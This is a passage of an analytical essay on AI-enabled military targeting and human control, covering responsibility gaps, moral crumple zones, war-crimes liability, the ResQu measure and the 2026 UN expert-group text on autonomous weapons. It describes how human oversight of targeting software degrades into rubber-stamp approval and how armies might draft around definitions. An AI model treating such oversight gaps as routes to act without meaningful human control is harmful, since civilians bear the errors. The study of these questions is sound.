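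This is a good reply to a general suspicion of software, and Woodcock's case against automated verdicts does not weaken it. Dorsey's emphasis on precautions arguably supports it, since an army that could find those nine extra people with little effort should do so. But while the commander has a reason to reconsider if the software detects fourteen people, detecting nobody does not show that no civilians are there. A family may be in the cellar, where the drone cannot see them. Someone who has learned that the software usually finds civilians may stop looking when it reports none. The West Point experiment could not test for this mistake, because participants always gave an answer before receiving any advice.

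The army can guard against it by allowing the software to add civilians to an estimate but never to remove them, and by requiring staff to check for civilians themselves even when the software detects none. Even then, better information protects civilians only if commanders use it for that purpose. If the reports about Where's Daddy? are correct, the software alerted the army when a man had gone home to his family. A commander could use such an alert to postpone the strike until the man left, or to decide when to bomb the house.

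## Who is responsible when agency is shared

A court can judge a commander's choice to bomb a house knowing that a family is inside. It is much harder to judge a strike in which everyone involved believed something false, partly because of what the software showed them. This difficulty gives defenders of the human-centred paradigm their best objection to its critics. If people and machines decide together and nobody can divide the decision between them, each person can blame the rest of the system, and perhaps nobody will be held responsible for the deaths.

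### The responsibility gap

The objection builds on an older argument about machines that learn. In *The responsibility gap*, the philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. To control something in his sense, a person must know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely between alternatives.

Ordinary machines fit this principle well. The operator knows from the manual what the machine will do, so she controls it and is responsible for how she uses it. If it does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. But a machine that learns while in use changes the rules it follows, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict its behaviour. Matthias imagines office lifts that adapt to traffic and one day leave an executive stuck on an upper floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. Systems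 that learn by trial and error have to make errors to learn. Matthias concludes that nobody can justly be blamed for such errors, and since he thinks society will not give up these machines, he expects the gap in responsibility to widen.

Robert Sparrow, who later co-wrote the article on minotaurs, applied a similar argument to weapons in "Killer Robots" (2007). He added the premise that killing in war is permissible only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths. He argued that the programmers cannot be held responsible for what a truly autonomous weapon chooses to do, especially if they warned the army about its limits, and that the commander cannot be held responsible for choices her orders did not determine. Nor can the weapon, because it cannot suffer and so cannot be punished. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is wrong.

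Both arguments depend on a demanding idea of control. The owner of a dangerous dog cannot predict whom it will bite, but he knows that it bites, and he is to blame if he lets it loose in a playground. Matthias accepts in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts without a proper warning, but he calls this a different point. For weapons it is probably the main point, because an army that uses software with a known error rate can foresee mistakes even if it cannot predict which ones.

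Sparrow's argument does not directly apply when software only proposes the target and an officer approves the attack. But the critics' account of targeting extends the argument to this case, because an officer whose beliefs about a lorry came from the software may not know the relevant facts, and then he fails Matthias's test as well. The critique therefore does make the problem larger, as the objection claims. The objection is mistaken, however, if it depends on responsibility being a fixed amount divided among everyone involved. Two doctors who both ignore the same allergy warning can each be fully to blame for the patient's death. A person may be excused by ignorance or powerlessness, but not merely because others contributed.

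### The nearest operator

After an accident, people often blame someone who could have done little to prevent it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver by crumpling in a crash. A human operator becomes a "moral crumple zone" by absorbing the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the crash of Air France Flight 447 into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. A pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the aircraft stalled. At extreme angles the computer treated the readings as invalid, which silenced the stall warning. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. All 228 people on board died. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus already knew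 that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them on other aircraft.

Elish traces part of the problem to certification. Regulators approve the autopilot as software, and it counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. They don't certify how the pilot and autopilot work together. When that interaction fails, the software has still met its standard, so the pilot is the only part of the system that can have malfunctioned. This supports the critics of the human-machine binary, because investigators who assign each fault to either the human or the machine will blame the human for a fault in the interaction between them.

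In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Within days the local police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault, but did not rule out charges against the safety driver, who had been looking down. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the software had failed to recognise the woman as a pedestrian, and that the car's own automatic braking was off while Uber's software was driving.

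Elish accepts that operators can be at fault. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that the reactor needed, but they had no direct gauge of the cooling water and inferred its level from a tank that stayed full. She also accepts that operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the press and the lawsuits blamed the machine and its manufacturer. The technicians had no way of knowing anything was wrong, and investigators had worked for months before the public heard about it.

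Elish illustrates her concept with a handful of accidents, which cannot show how often this happens. She also writes about public blame, mostly in America, rather than legal liability, but the two are connected. American regulations make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, and she notes that courts have consistently upheld this no matter how much the autopilot does. Bo sees the same tendency to blame the user in some cases about self-driving cars.

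War differs in that the public usually cannot see the operator, and his superiors may protect him because his guilt would raise questions about theirs. Bo quotes the legal scholar Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan, who describe how blame disappears after a strike that kills civilians. The analyst feels the commander pushed him into an unrealistic estimate of casualties, while the commander believes she acted on good information and stayed within the limits. So an army may blame the nearest operator after one strike and nobody after the next, and neither outcome depends on finding out who could have prevented the deaths.

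### One wrongful strike

In the lorry example, software marked the lorry as a probable ammunition carrier, an officer approved the entry and a pilot fired. Suppose the lorry was carrying flour, the explosion killed nine people in the flats beside it, and the International Criminal Court has jurisdiction.

Under the Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty, it is a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians or civilian objects, or to launch an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm clearly excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. A mistake of fact is a defence if it means that the accused lacked the intent or knowledge the crime requires. The officer thought he was attacking ammunition, so he did not intend to attack a civilian object. On the charge of excessive harm, the judges would have to consider the advantage he expected, which was the destruction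 of shells. The outcome therefore depends mostly on what he knew.

| What investigators find | The officer | His commander | The state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| He made every feasible check and still believed the lorry held shells | No crime | No crime | Probably no breach, though lawyers disagree about honest mistakes |
| He believed it held shells but skipped an easy check | Probably no war crime, though his own army might punish him for neglect | Not guilty through command responsibility | Breach of the duty to verify |
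| He saw a serious risk that it held flour and approved the strike anyway | Disputed | Depends on whether the officer committed a crime | Breach |
| He knew it held flour | War crime | Guilty if she knew or should have known and failed to act | Breach |

Lawyers disagree about whether the officer who saw the risk is guilty of a crime because international courts have used different standards. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić in 2003 and held that recklessness can be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. The International Criminal Court has been stricter, and Bo cites a 2008 decision in which its judges required direct intent.

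Command responsibility makes a superior criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates under her effective control, if she knew about them or, under the Rome Statute, should have known. It applies only when a subordinate has committed a crime, which limits its use even for tasks that many people share, where it seems most suitable. If an officer makes an honest mistake, there is no crime for his commander to prevent. The software cannot count as the subordinate, since it can neither commit a crime nor be punished.

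The commander's own policy may put her at greater legal risk. Suppose she ordered officers to approve the software's proposals after a brief glance, knowing that one in ten was wrong, as the army reportedly knew about Lavender. She did not know that this lorry held flour, but she could be practically certain that some of a thousand approved attacks would hit civilians. The Rome Statute treats a person as intending a consequence if she is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. A prosecutor could argue that she met this test. Her lawyers would answer that she directed every attack at fighters and accepted mistakes as a side effect. No court has settled whether knowledge of an error rate amounts to intent, and the answer would matter far more than whether any officer who followed the policy is guilty.

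The engineers who set the software's threshold are even harder to convict. They acted months before the deaths, and an officer's approval came in between. To convict them of aiding a crime, the court would also need proof that they acted for the purpose of facilitating it. The court cannot try the company that employed them, because it tries only individuals.

State responsibility is best suited to shared decisions, because a state answers for the conduct of its armed forces as a whole, and a breach of the duty to verify does not generally require proof of a guilty mind. If the analysts, the officer and the commander together failed to make a feasible check, nobody has to work out which of them contributed most. But the state can avoid responsibility if the checks were adequate, and survivors rarely have a court where they can sue it. A ruling against the state may also bring them compensation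 and an explanation without naming a wrongdoer. That would meet the practical need for someone to answer, but perhaps not Sparrow's demand that someone deserve the blame.

### Crimes of omission and risk

Heller does not think any of this counts against autonomous weapons. A soldier who attacks a vehicle because he genuinely believes it is an enemy tank commits no crime either. He thinks the gap is a problem only if it is larger for autonomous weapons than for soldiers, and he expects better target recognition to make it smaller.

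Bo accepts that the gap already exists but not that it is inevitable. She suspects that armies use the word "mistake" to hide failures in how they organise targeting. She also thinks that comparing human errors with machine errors misdescribes many strikes, because one error often produces the next. Jonathan Kwik, another legal scholar, calls a human mistake "forced" if earlier faults in the system made it inevitable. An officer makes such a mistake by relying on a six-hour-old image that the screen presents as live. Bo therefore wants accountability for the errors of the whole socio-technical system.

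When she wrote, nobody had prosecuted a war crime committed with an AWS or with AI-enabled targeting software, so she set out how each element of a crime might have to change.

The first element is the act. If the user did not choose the particular target, it is unclear whether the attack counts as the user's act, or under what conditions it could count as the act of the programmers or the weapon's reviewers. Bo expects prosecutors to rely more on omissions, because people will increasingly supervise software and civilians will die when those supervisors fail to intervene. She expects the mental element to shift from intent towards knowledge and risk, so that courts ask whether the accused could foresee and understand the danger. Causation would also depend on what the developer or user could foresee. She warns that with some opaque software, a court may be unable to establish causation.

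Together, these changes would bring the reckless officer within the criminal law and might bring in his commander and the engineers. They also create a risk, which Bo herself identifies, that courts will misplace responsibility on the operator. A crime of failing to supervise applies most obviously to the supervisor, whose task Bode and Watts found "impossibly complex" in some air-defence systems. Prosecutors could then make supervisors a moral crumple zone in criminal law, as newspapers habitually do in their reporting. To avoid this, a court would have to ask whether the supervisor had enough time and information to notice the error, and then examine the role of whoever decided how much he got.

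Judges also may not convict someone for an act that was not a crime at the time, so states would probably have to amend the Rome Statute before the International Criminal Court could punish every reckless attack. States that use such software have little reason to agree. A national parliament could act sooner by making it an offence for its own country's officers to approve strikes recklessly.

### Layers of control

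Hughes (2020), in *Law, life, death, responsibility, and control*, a Lancaster University doctoral thesis, argues that existing law mostly suffices. His argument is partly practical, since he thinks new international rules on autonomous weapons are unlikely. He places the weapon at the centre of four "layers of control". Politicians decide whether to fight with such weapons. Reviewers decide whether to approve a weapon and for which uses. Developers determine how it recognises targets and civilians, and commanders decide how to use it in an attack. Each layer narrows what the weapon can do, and the people in each layer are responsible for their own decisions.

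Hughes treats the weapon as a legal agent through which people such as its developers act. A developer who deliberately programs it to attack civilians has used it as an instrument, as a crime boss may use an underling. Hughes takes this reasoning from the "control of the crime" approach at the International Criminal Court. He also proposes a modest change in the law that would hold reviewers responsible for approving a weapon when they know, or should know, about faults that could make its use unlawful.

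Hughes does not deny that people and weapons form a socio-technical system, but he rejects a proposal to give that system a form of legal personality, because individual wrongdoers could use it to avoid responsibility. His objection is a good answer to the claim that the law needs new subjects, and it applies equally to Arvidsson and Sjöstedt's suggestion that a drone swarm might count as a warfighter. Hughes can accept much of the critics' description and still assign every duty to a person.

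Hughes is less convincing when he says the responsibility gap is far smaller than opponents of AWS suggest. Showing that someone had control does not show that they had a guilty mind. Suppose the politicians, the reviewer, the developers and the commander all acted in good faith, and each made a small, understandable mistake. Hughes's framework would identify all of them, but a court could not convict any of them of a war crime. The framework works best for deliberate misuse, whereas Matthias was worried about harm that nobody intended.

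Hughes concedes some gaps. Developers who build an unlawful weapon before a war begins might escape international prosecution, because a war crime must be connected to an armed conflict. Manufacturers are not subject to international criminal law as companies. He would leave both cases to national courts, but admits that when several firms in different countries build a weapon together, it may be extremely difficult to establish which of them caused a fault. He also accepts that some users may be unable to understand a system well enough to foresee what it will do.

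Although he writes about weapons, his layers fit the strike on the lorry quite well. The main difference is in the layer of review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare, and lawyers disagree about whether this covers software that only recommends targets. If an army decides that it does not, the software may reach headquarters without anyone having been legally required to ask how often it misidentifies flour as shells.

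### Permission signed in advance

If nobody can deliberate during an attack, one solution is to record who deliberated before it. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes an "advance control directive", a document in which a commander specifies what a system may do while people cannot intervene. She models it on the advance care directive, which patients use to refuse certain treatments in case they later become unable to decide.

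The commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers and other specialists, using simulations that run at a speed people can follow. The simulations would slow down a cyber-defence that reacts in milliseconds and speed up an undersea patrol on which almost nothing happens. The directive would list the system's abilities and weaknesses, the permitted missions and conditions, the commander's goals and the risks she accepts. It would also distinguish the functions the manufacturer is responsible for from the behaviour the commander has authorised.

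Devitt holds that commanders are responsible only if they decide freely, know the relevant facts and are capable of the task. She uses the term "cooked apple", as opposed to a bad apple, for a soldier who has lost all three conditions because of a diminished role in a complicated system, and she links this soldier to Elish's moral crumple zone. The directive is supposed to prevent this by ensuring that someone had a real opportunity to decide.

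An honest directive would also make it much easier to establish in court what a commander knew. If the directive records that the software confuses buses with lorries in the rain, and she authorises using the software in the rain, she cannot claim that she did not know about the problem. An army might respond by keeping its directives vague, so the rules would have to specify which test results a directive must contain.

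Devitt acknowledges the weakness of the medical model. Much evidence shows that advance care directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes in ways nobody discussed beforehand. War is at least as unpredictable. She replies that people can restrict what an autonomous system does, and that the system will not reconsider the agreement. But a directive can also go out of date because the software changes, and Klonowska found that engineers keep modifying such systems, sometimes at the front.

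Another difference is that a patient accepts risks for herself, whereas a commander accepts them for other people. Devitt answers, correctly, that the commander risks prosecution and psychological injury, but the people in the flats did not agree to any risk. The line between the manufacturer's part and the commander's could also fail in the same way as the autopilot's certificate. If the software and the commander's instructions were each reasonable but worked badly together, neither part of the document would account for the fault. The commander might well take the blame because she signed it.

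### Measuring the operator's share

Two engineers at Tel Aviv University have tried to calculate how much an operator really contributes. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, distinguish a person's official duties from her causal responsibility, her actual influence on what happens. They measure only the causal part:

operator's share = uncertainty left in the action once the machine's output is known ÷ total uncertainty in the action

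They measure uncertainty as entropy, a quantity from information theory. If an observer has to guess which of two actions someone will take, the entropy is one bit when both are equally likely and zero when one is certain.

Suppose the software recommends attacking half of the vehicles it examines and sparing the other half, and an officer follows 90 per cent of both kinds of recommendation. He then attacks half of the vehicles, so the uncertainty about whether he will attack any given one is one bit. For an observer who has seen the recommendation, the uncertainty falls to −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, so the officer's share is about 0.47. If he follows 99 per cent of the recommendations, his share drops to about 0.08, although he still makes the final decision on every attack.

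Douer and Meyer apply the model to a simplified weapon whose operator can always override it. They assume that she is perfectly rational, knows how good the machine is and wants the same things as its designers. If the machine is more than twice as good as she is at telling targets from other objects, her share of the responsibility falls below 20 per cent. If both are equally good, her share is 40 to 60 per cent, and if both are equally poor, it is 60 to 80 per cent. Because the model ignores time, her share is the same whether she has to approve attacks or only to veto them. They conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop is misleading, and that operators may face legal liability for outcomes to which they contributed very little.

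That conclusion supports Elish, but the number measures how unpredictable the operator is to someone who knows the machine's output, not how much blame he deserves. An officer who ignores the software and tosses a coin scores 1, the maximum. An officer who always does the opposite of what the software recommends scores 0, because he is perfectly predictable. One who studies every file for an hour and agrees with good software 99 per cent of the time gets the same 0.08 as one who approves almost everything without looking.

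The score also depends on which people the analyst counts. Suppose the software scans 1,000 people and proposes 100 as targets. An officer approves 95 of them and never sees the other 900. If the analyst counts all 1,000 people, the officer's share is about 0.06, because the software's selection almost determines who is attacked. If the analyst counts only the 100 people whose files the officer saw, his share is 1, because the software recommended attacking all of them and its recommendation therefore doesn't help predict which ones he will approve. If the army blamed the officer, it and his lawyer could each publish the figure that supported their case.

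The formula assumes that human and machine contributions can be separated. It credits the machine with everything its output predicts and the operator with the rest. If both would have reached the same correct answer independently, the machine gets the credit. If months of working with the software have taught the officer which lorries look suspicious, any effect of that learning that the current recommendation does not predict counts as his own. Critics of the human-machine binary deny that anyone can separate the two contributions, and the formula does not establish where to divide them, because whoever applies it must first decide which variables belong to the machine.

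A designer can still use the model to compare two versions of a system if she counts the same way for both. A share near zero would indicate that the operator's approval is changing very little, and she could then find out why by planting known errors among the recommendations. The officer's share of 0.08 is not 8 per cent of the blame, and the rest does not fall on the machine, because people chose its training data and threshold and decided how many seconds the officer had for each file.

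## Whether rules on human control can meet the critique

A rule that covers only the officer leaves out the people who chose the training data, set the threshold and decided how many seconds he had. Lawmakers could correct this by changing whom the law addresses, as Arvidsson and Sjöstedt want when they reject any priority for humankind. Or they could leave every duty with people and understand "human control" broadly enough to cover those earlier choices. Most of the critics' arguments require only the second change. Bode wants people to keep their agency in practice, and even Jones, who wants to regulate all technologies that kill, would do so through licences and public oversight, which bind people.

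A hypothetical example can show how much a broader understanding would change. In an eight-hour shift, a headquarters' software scans drone video and flags 240 lorries as ammunition carriers. It displays only lorries that score above 80 per cent, a threshold that a contractor set last year. One officer reviews them all, so he has two minutes for each. The software is wrong about one lorry in eight, mostly because it mistakes sacks of flour for crates of shells, a fault that the engineers know about but the officer doesn't.

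### Two conditions for the whole system

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed an influential, broad account of human control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that a person controls an action if it comes from a process that is her own and responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied this theory to whole systems of people, devices and procedures, and arrived at two conditions for meaningful human control.

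They call the first condition tracking, which requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. The second, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and to accept that others may hold her responsible for its effects.

An army could test tracking at the headquarters by taking recorded cases, replacing the shells with flour, and counting how many attacks the headquarters still approved. If the number hardly changed, the headquarters would not be responding to the fact that makes these attacks lawful. The test treats the officer and the software as one unit, so nobody has to divide the decision between them. The critics' main objection to older ideas of control therefore doesn't apply.

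Tracing fails at this headquarters for the more mundane reason that the necessary knowledge exists but no single person has all of it. The engineers know about the flour but have never heard of the town. The officer knows the town has a bakery but doesn't know the software has this fault, and his commander knows neither. A ten-minute briefing might fix that, though it would give the officer no more time per file.

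Neither of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions requires anyone to approve an attack. An autonomous weapon could meet both, and this headquarters fails both even though a man approves every strike. Critics of the human-machine binary may welcome that result, but Brehm and others who object to killing by profile would not, because a weapon could meet the conditions without anyone having considered the person it kills.

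Tracking also depends on whose reasons are relevant. If a commander regards every man of fighting age as a fighter, a system that follows her reasons will kill civilians. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can reply that hers are not good moral reasons, but that reply relies on a moral standard, when control alone had seemed to be enough. In targeting, IHL can supply a minimum standard, which establishes that flour is not a lawful target but not how many deaths would be excessive.

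### Control across the life cycle

Other accounts spread control over a system's life, from development and testing to use and later evaluation. Britain defended a version of this during the UN expert group's final week of talks (31 August to 4 September 2026). According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the British delegate argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an army may need. She warned that focusing narrowly on responsibility at one point in the life cycle could miss important forms of governance.

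At the headquarters, this approach includes choices that a rule about the officer would not cover. Someone would have to justify the threshold, measure how often the software misclassifies flour as shells, and report the results of past strikes to the engineers.

But if control can happen at any stage, an army may point to its careful testing when someone complains about the two minutes. Whether one stage can make up for another depends on what people could know at each. No tester could have known that a particular lorry would load flour this morning, so somebody has to check near the time of the attack. Testers with labelled examples could find out in an afternoon that the software systematically confuses sacks with crates, but the officer could review files for a month without noticing, since he rarely learns what a lorry was carrying. A useful life-cycle rule would require the people who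 can catch each kind of mistake to check for it, and would not let an army offset a missing check at one stage with extra effort at another.

### From control to command

Some military researchers would give up the word "control" altogether. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that control conflicts with autonomy because it assumes a person who watches a machine closely and can intervene. An enemy will jam the connection that person needs, and waiting for her sacrifices the speed for which the army bought the machine. The researchers prefer "meaningful human command", a term they take from Devitt. Devitt's proposal centres on a document that authorises specific behaviour in advance, whereas theirs extends the way armies already delegate to people.

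Under "mission command", which goes back about 150 years to the Prussian army, a commander states her purpose, the result she wants and the risk she accepts. Her subordinates then decide how to achieve that result. Hepworth and colleagues would let machines act as such subordinates, within the limits of the commander's intent.

They reproduce an assessment of machines that gives a reason for doubt. According to this assessment, machines can accept risk, but can follow a commander's intent or show initiative only in some circumstances, and cannot take part in mutual trust. Yet mission command relies on these abilities. A lieutenant ordered to cut off the enemy's ammunition will spare a lorry full of flour, even if her orders don't mention flour, because she understands what they are for. Software at the headquarters lacks that understanding, because it has only a threshold and a learned representation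 of a crate.

Hepworth and colleagues also define meaningful human control as direct oversight with the power to intervene, which makes it easy to reject. Many governments that want human control accept that it can be indirect. Hepworth and colleagues list four elements that definitions of control tend to share: a trained and well-informed operator, a practical way to intervene, a predictable and reliable system, and accountability throughout the system's life. A commander who delegates to a machine would still need all of these except the way to intervene, and would want that too whenever the connection allowed it.

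The idea of command would help in one way at the headquarters, because a commander who has to state how much risk she accepts would set the threshold herself instead of leaving it to the contractor. She would have to learn that a threshold of 80 per cent means thirty wrong proposals per shift, and either accept that number or change the threshold. But Hepworth and colleagues go too far when they conclude that a chain of responsibility is always present, since such a chain, like Hughes's layers of control, may contain nobody who is to blame.

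### What the person in the loop is for

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price identified a weakness in laws on algorithms generally. Lawmakers who worry about an algorithm often add a person to the process without asking what that person can do. In a passage that Bode quotes, the scholars write that this approach does not typically "account for the humans' needs, skills, or frailties".

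They point out that a person may be there to correct mistakes, to give the people affected a human being to deal with, to slow the process down, or to take the blame. Each purpose requires a different working arrangement. If the officer at the headquarters is there to correct mistakes, he needs the original video, more than two minutes and a commander who tolerates refusals. If he is there to slow the process down, he doesn't need to look at any evidence. If he is there to answer for the strikes, he needs at least to know about the flour. A law that requires only "a human in the loop" lets the army claim that he serves all these purposes when he may be equipped for none of them.

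This criticism affects some of the broader accounts more than others. It mostly does not apply to tracking, which tests whether the headquarters spares the flour lorries, regardless of who is in the room. Life-cycle control is more vulnerable, because a government could add a reviewer at every stage and still not ask what any of them can find out. Meaningful human command is the most vulnerable, because it puts a person at the top but what she can achieve depends on what other people have told her about the software.

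### What states agreed in September 2026

The expert group in Geneva had for some time been moving away from focusing on the operator's last-minute decision. It had replaced "meaningful human control" with "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that in 2025 the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, asked delegations whether the law always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages a target, or whether people can sometimes exercise judgement and control beforehand.

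On 4 September 2026 the group adopted a set of "elements of an instrument" by consensus. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries supported it. The elements are not a treaty, and states left open whether they would become one. In den Bosch presented them the following week to the committee preparing the CCW's review conference. According to the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the elements require "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, and describe how people exercise both. They also include measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life and measures on responsibility and accountability.

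The drafts contained more detail. According to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the July version called for tests in realistic and variable conditions, and for predictable and reliable functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets. People planning an attack would be able to limit the types of target, the area and the duration. In another United Nations transcript, Peru's delegate responded to a revised draft on 3 September, welcoming its provisions on unintended bias and automation bias, and legal reviews that would also cover modified systems. Accountability stays with people, as in the 2019 guiding principles. Critics such as Bode and Greipl have asked for much of this, although the drafters wrote it for weapons.

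Delegations argued most about control while a weapon is operating. In the final week, the chair changed the draft's "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". Israel supported the change because it thought the old order suggested continuous human control. Pakistan objected that "control" without "human" might suggest that a machine could control itself. In its view, only people set the area, the duration and the target profile. The new order matters less than Pakistan feared, because the draft also specified that human beings exercise the control, directly or indirectly.

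The more important disagreement was about what people must be able to do after they activate a weapon. One of the chair's versions let people exercise control indirectly, provided they determined that the use would comply with the law. Pakistan warned that this determination could become a substitute for control. A commander who judged in good faith that an attack would be lawful could meet the requirement even if she could do nothing about what the weapon did next. Israel thought the same wording was too demanding, because someone might read it as requiring a human determination each time the weapon was used. Ireland proposed that people should remain able to put their judgement into effect throughout the weapon's operation.

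Singapore replied that this was impossible in air defence, where a threat arrives within seconds. Norway answered that Ireland's wording did not require constant control. If the law requires a judgement at a certain time, someone must be able to apply it to the weapon then. That is a good answer for the drone searching a wood for tanks. If its operator learns that refugees have entered the wood, Article 57 requires him to reconsider the attack, which is useless if he cannot recall the drone. The answer is weaker for the air-defence gun, because either the law requires no new judgement during those seconds or nobody can make one.

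States weakened the text in several places before they adopted it. The chair dropped a paragraph on making, acquiring, stockpiling and transferring weapons that could not lawfully be used. According to the United Nations transcript of that session, he explained that some delegations would not accept "shall", while "should" might dilute existing obligations. This left a gap in a text based on the life cycle of weapons. The revised draft also removed the requirement that systems be explainable and added the words "as feasible" to the paragraph on factors that guide human judgement. Sri Lanka said this could turn a legal duty into a matter of operational preference. Stop Killer Robots feared that states would read the measures for control as "an optional menu".

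Another late change affects the tracing condition. The chair thought it difficult to ensure that people understand a system, so he amended the text to require only that they *can* understand it. In his later summary, this requirement covers a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require someone who actually understands the system. If the elements covered the headquarters software, the engineers' records on flour might satisfy the weaker requirement even if nobody ever sent them to the officer.

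### Whether decision-support software falls outside

The headquarters software is almost certainly not covered by the definition in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), which required a system to include "one or more weapons". The software has no weapons and does not engage targets.

The exclusion is narrower than it looks, though. According to the United Nations transcript, hours before the group adopted the elements, the chair said for the record that the group understood the definition to depend on a system's capability, and that it had considered and rejected definitions based on a system's purpose or primary function. If an army connected the software to armed drones so that the approval step could be switched off, the combination would therefore seem to be an autonomous weapon even if officers approved every strike. This deals with part of the problem Sari found in earlier drafts,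 where an operator's nominal approval might have taken a system outside the definition. An army could still stay outside the definition by building a system that cannot fire until someone presses a button.

The chair also confirmed that a weapon is excluded if people determined the "specific group of targets" themselves, but not if they only set a category. Suppose the officer approves the software's 240 lorries as a single list and drones then attack them. It is unclear whether he determined the group himself. If approving the list is enough, the drones fall outside the definition even though software chose every target. If he has to have assessed the lorries independently, the drones are covered, and lawyers will have to ask how he reached his view. The chair's explanation works only if lawyers can tell a person's determination from a machine's, which critics of the human-machine binary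 dispute. Lawyers could settle the matter without a philosophical theory by requiring that a person examine evidence about each target, with a real opportunity to reject it, before the list counts as his.

### How states divided

Governments divided differently from scholars. Israel told the expert group that people can exercise judgement through a system's design, its operating limits and the decision to activate it, without continuous supervision. Scholars of distributed agency describe decision-making in a similar way, but Israel used the point to argue against additional duties at the time of an attack. It also wanted the group to present the control measures as examples of practical tools. Norway and Pakistan, which wanted firmer duties, kept insisting on a human role. A broader understanding of control can therefore reduce an operator's legal duties unless it adds duties elsewhere.

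Türkiye accepted the elements on the understanding that the references to control and human judgement created no new legal standard, and that the work should not lead to a binding instrument. Russia told the preparatory committee that human control was important but that states should choose its forms and methods for themselves. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, but it still wanted the elements to become the basis for negotiations. Before the session, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the draft.

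The review conference ended on 21 November 2026 with a compromise. Most countries supported a legally binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one, Yeni Şafak reports. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the expert group instead has two years to "develop" an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol. UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu told reporters that the path to a binding instrument was "still open", according to Anews. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate and pointed out that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations a month earlier.

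The conference did not set out to regulate software that proposes targets to people. Anyone who wants rules for such software therefore has to look mainly to other instruments or persuade the expert group to interpret its subject broadly.

### Rules that could reach the headquarters

In 2025 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published a comparison of autonomous weapons and AI decision-support systems in targeting. Both can influence which targets an army attacks and how much its people use their own judgement. The comparison suggests that some rules could serve for both, such as tests for reliability and training about automation bias. But a limit on how long a weapon may search would apply only to autonomous weapons, and a minimum time for reviewing a target file would apply only to decision-support systems, because an autonomous weapon sends nobody a file to review.

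Legal review is one instrument that could cover both. Klonowska argued in 2022 that decision-support software should undergo the review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires. The argument is that software which proposes targets can change how an army attacks as much as a new missile can. Bode cites Klonowska's paper for the point that such software often lacks the context needed to understand human behaviour. A reviewer could ask about this limitation. For the headquarters, she would want to know how often the software mistakes flour for shells, and how many of those errors an officer would catch in two minutes.

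A legal reviewer would have to test the officer and the software together. Testing only the software would repeat the mistake Elish found in the certification of autopilots. The reviewer would also need to know when an update requires a new review. Lowering the threshold from 80 to 70 per cent changes a single number in the code but might double the proposals, so the need for a new review should depend on how an update affects errors and workload. The main weakness of these reviews is that each state reviews its own systems and seldom publishes the results. States that never joined Additional Protocol I may also deny that they have to review anything. Türkiye, which is not a party, told the expert group that each state should conduct reviews according to its own obligations.

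Armies could also limit how many targets an officer may approve. The expert group had discussed a similar limit on the number of engagements for weapons, but the chair's text no longer included it by the final week. Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC asked for it to be restored. Norway argued that if a weapon needs new authorisation after a certain number of attacks, someone has to check that it is still doing what the commander intended.

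The same reasoning applies to approvals. Suppose officers catch one in five wrong proposals with a two-minute check and half with a ten-minute check, and approve all the correct ones.

| Arrangement, per shift | Files reviewed | Wrong targets approved | Correct targets approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One officer, two minutes each | 240 | 24 | 210 |
| Five officers, ten minutes each | 240 | 15 | 210 |
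| One officer, ten minutes each | 48 | 3 | 42 |

Giving one officer ten minutes per file cuts the wrong approvals from 24 to 3. Of the 21 mistakes avoided, nine are due to more careful checking and twelve to the army attacking far fewer targets. The army would consider the 168 lawful targets it gave up a serious loss. It could keep them by employing five officers, so the rule partly determines how much an army spends on caution.

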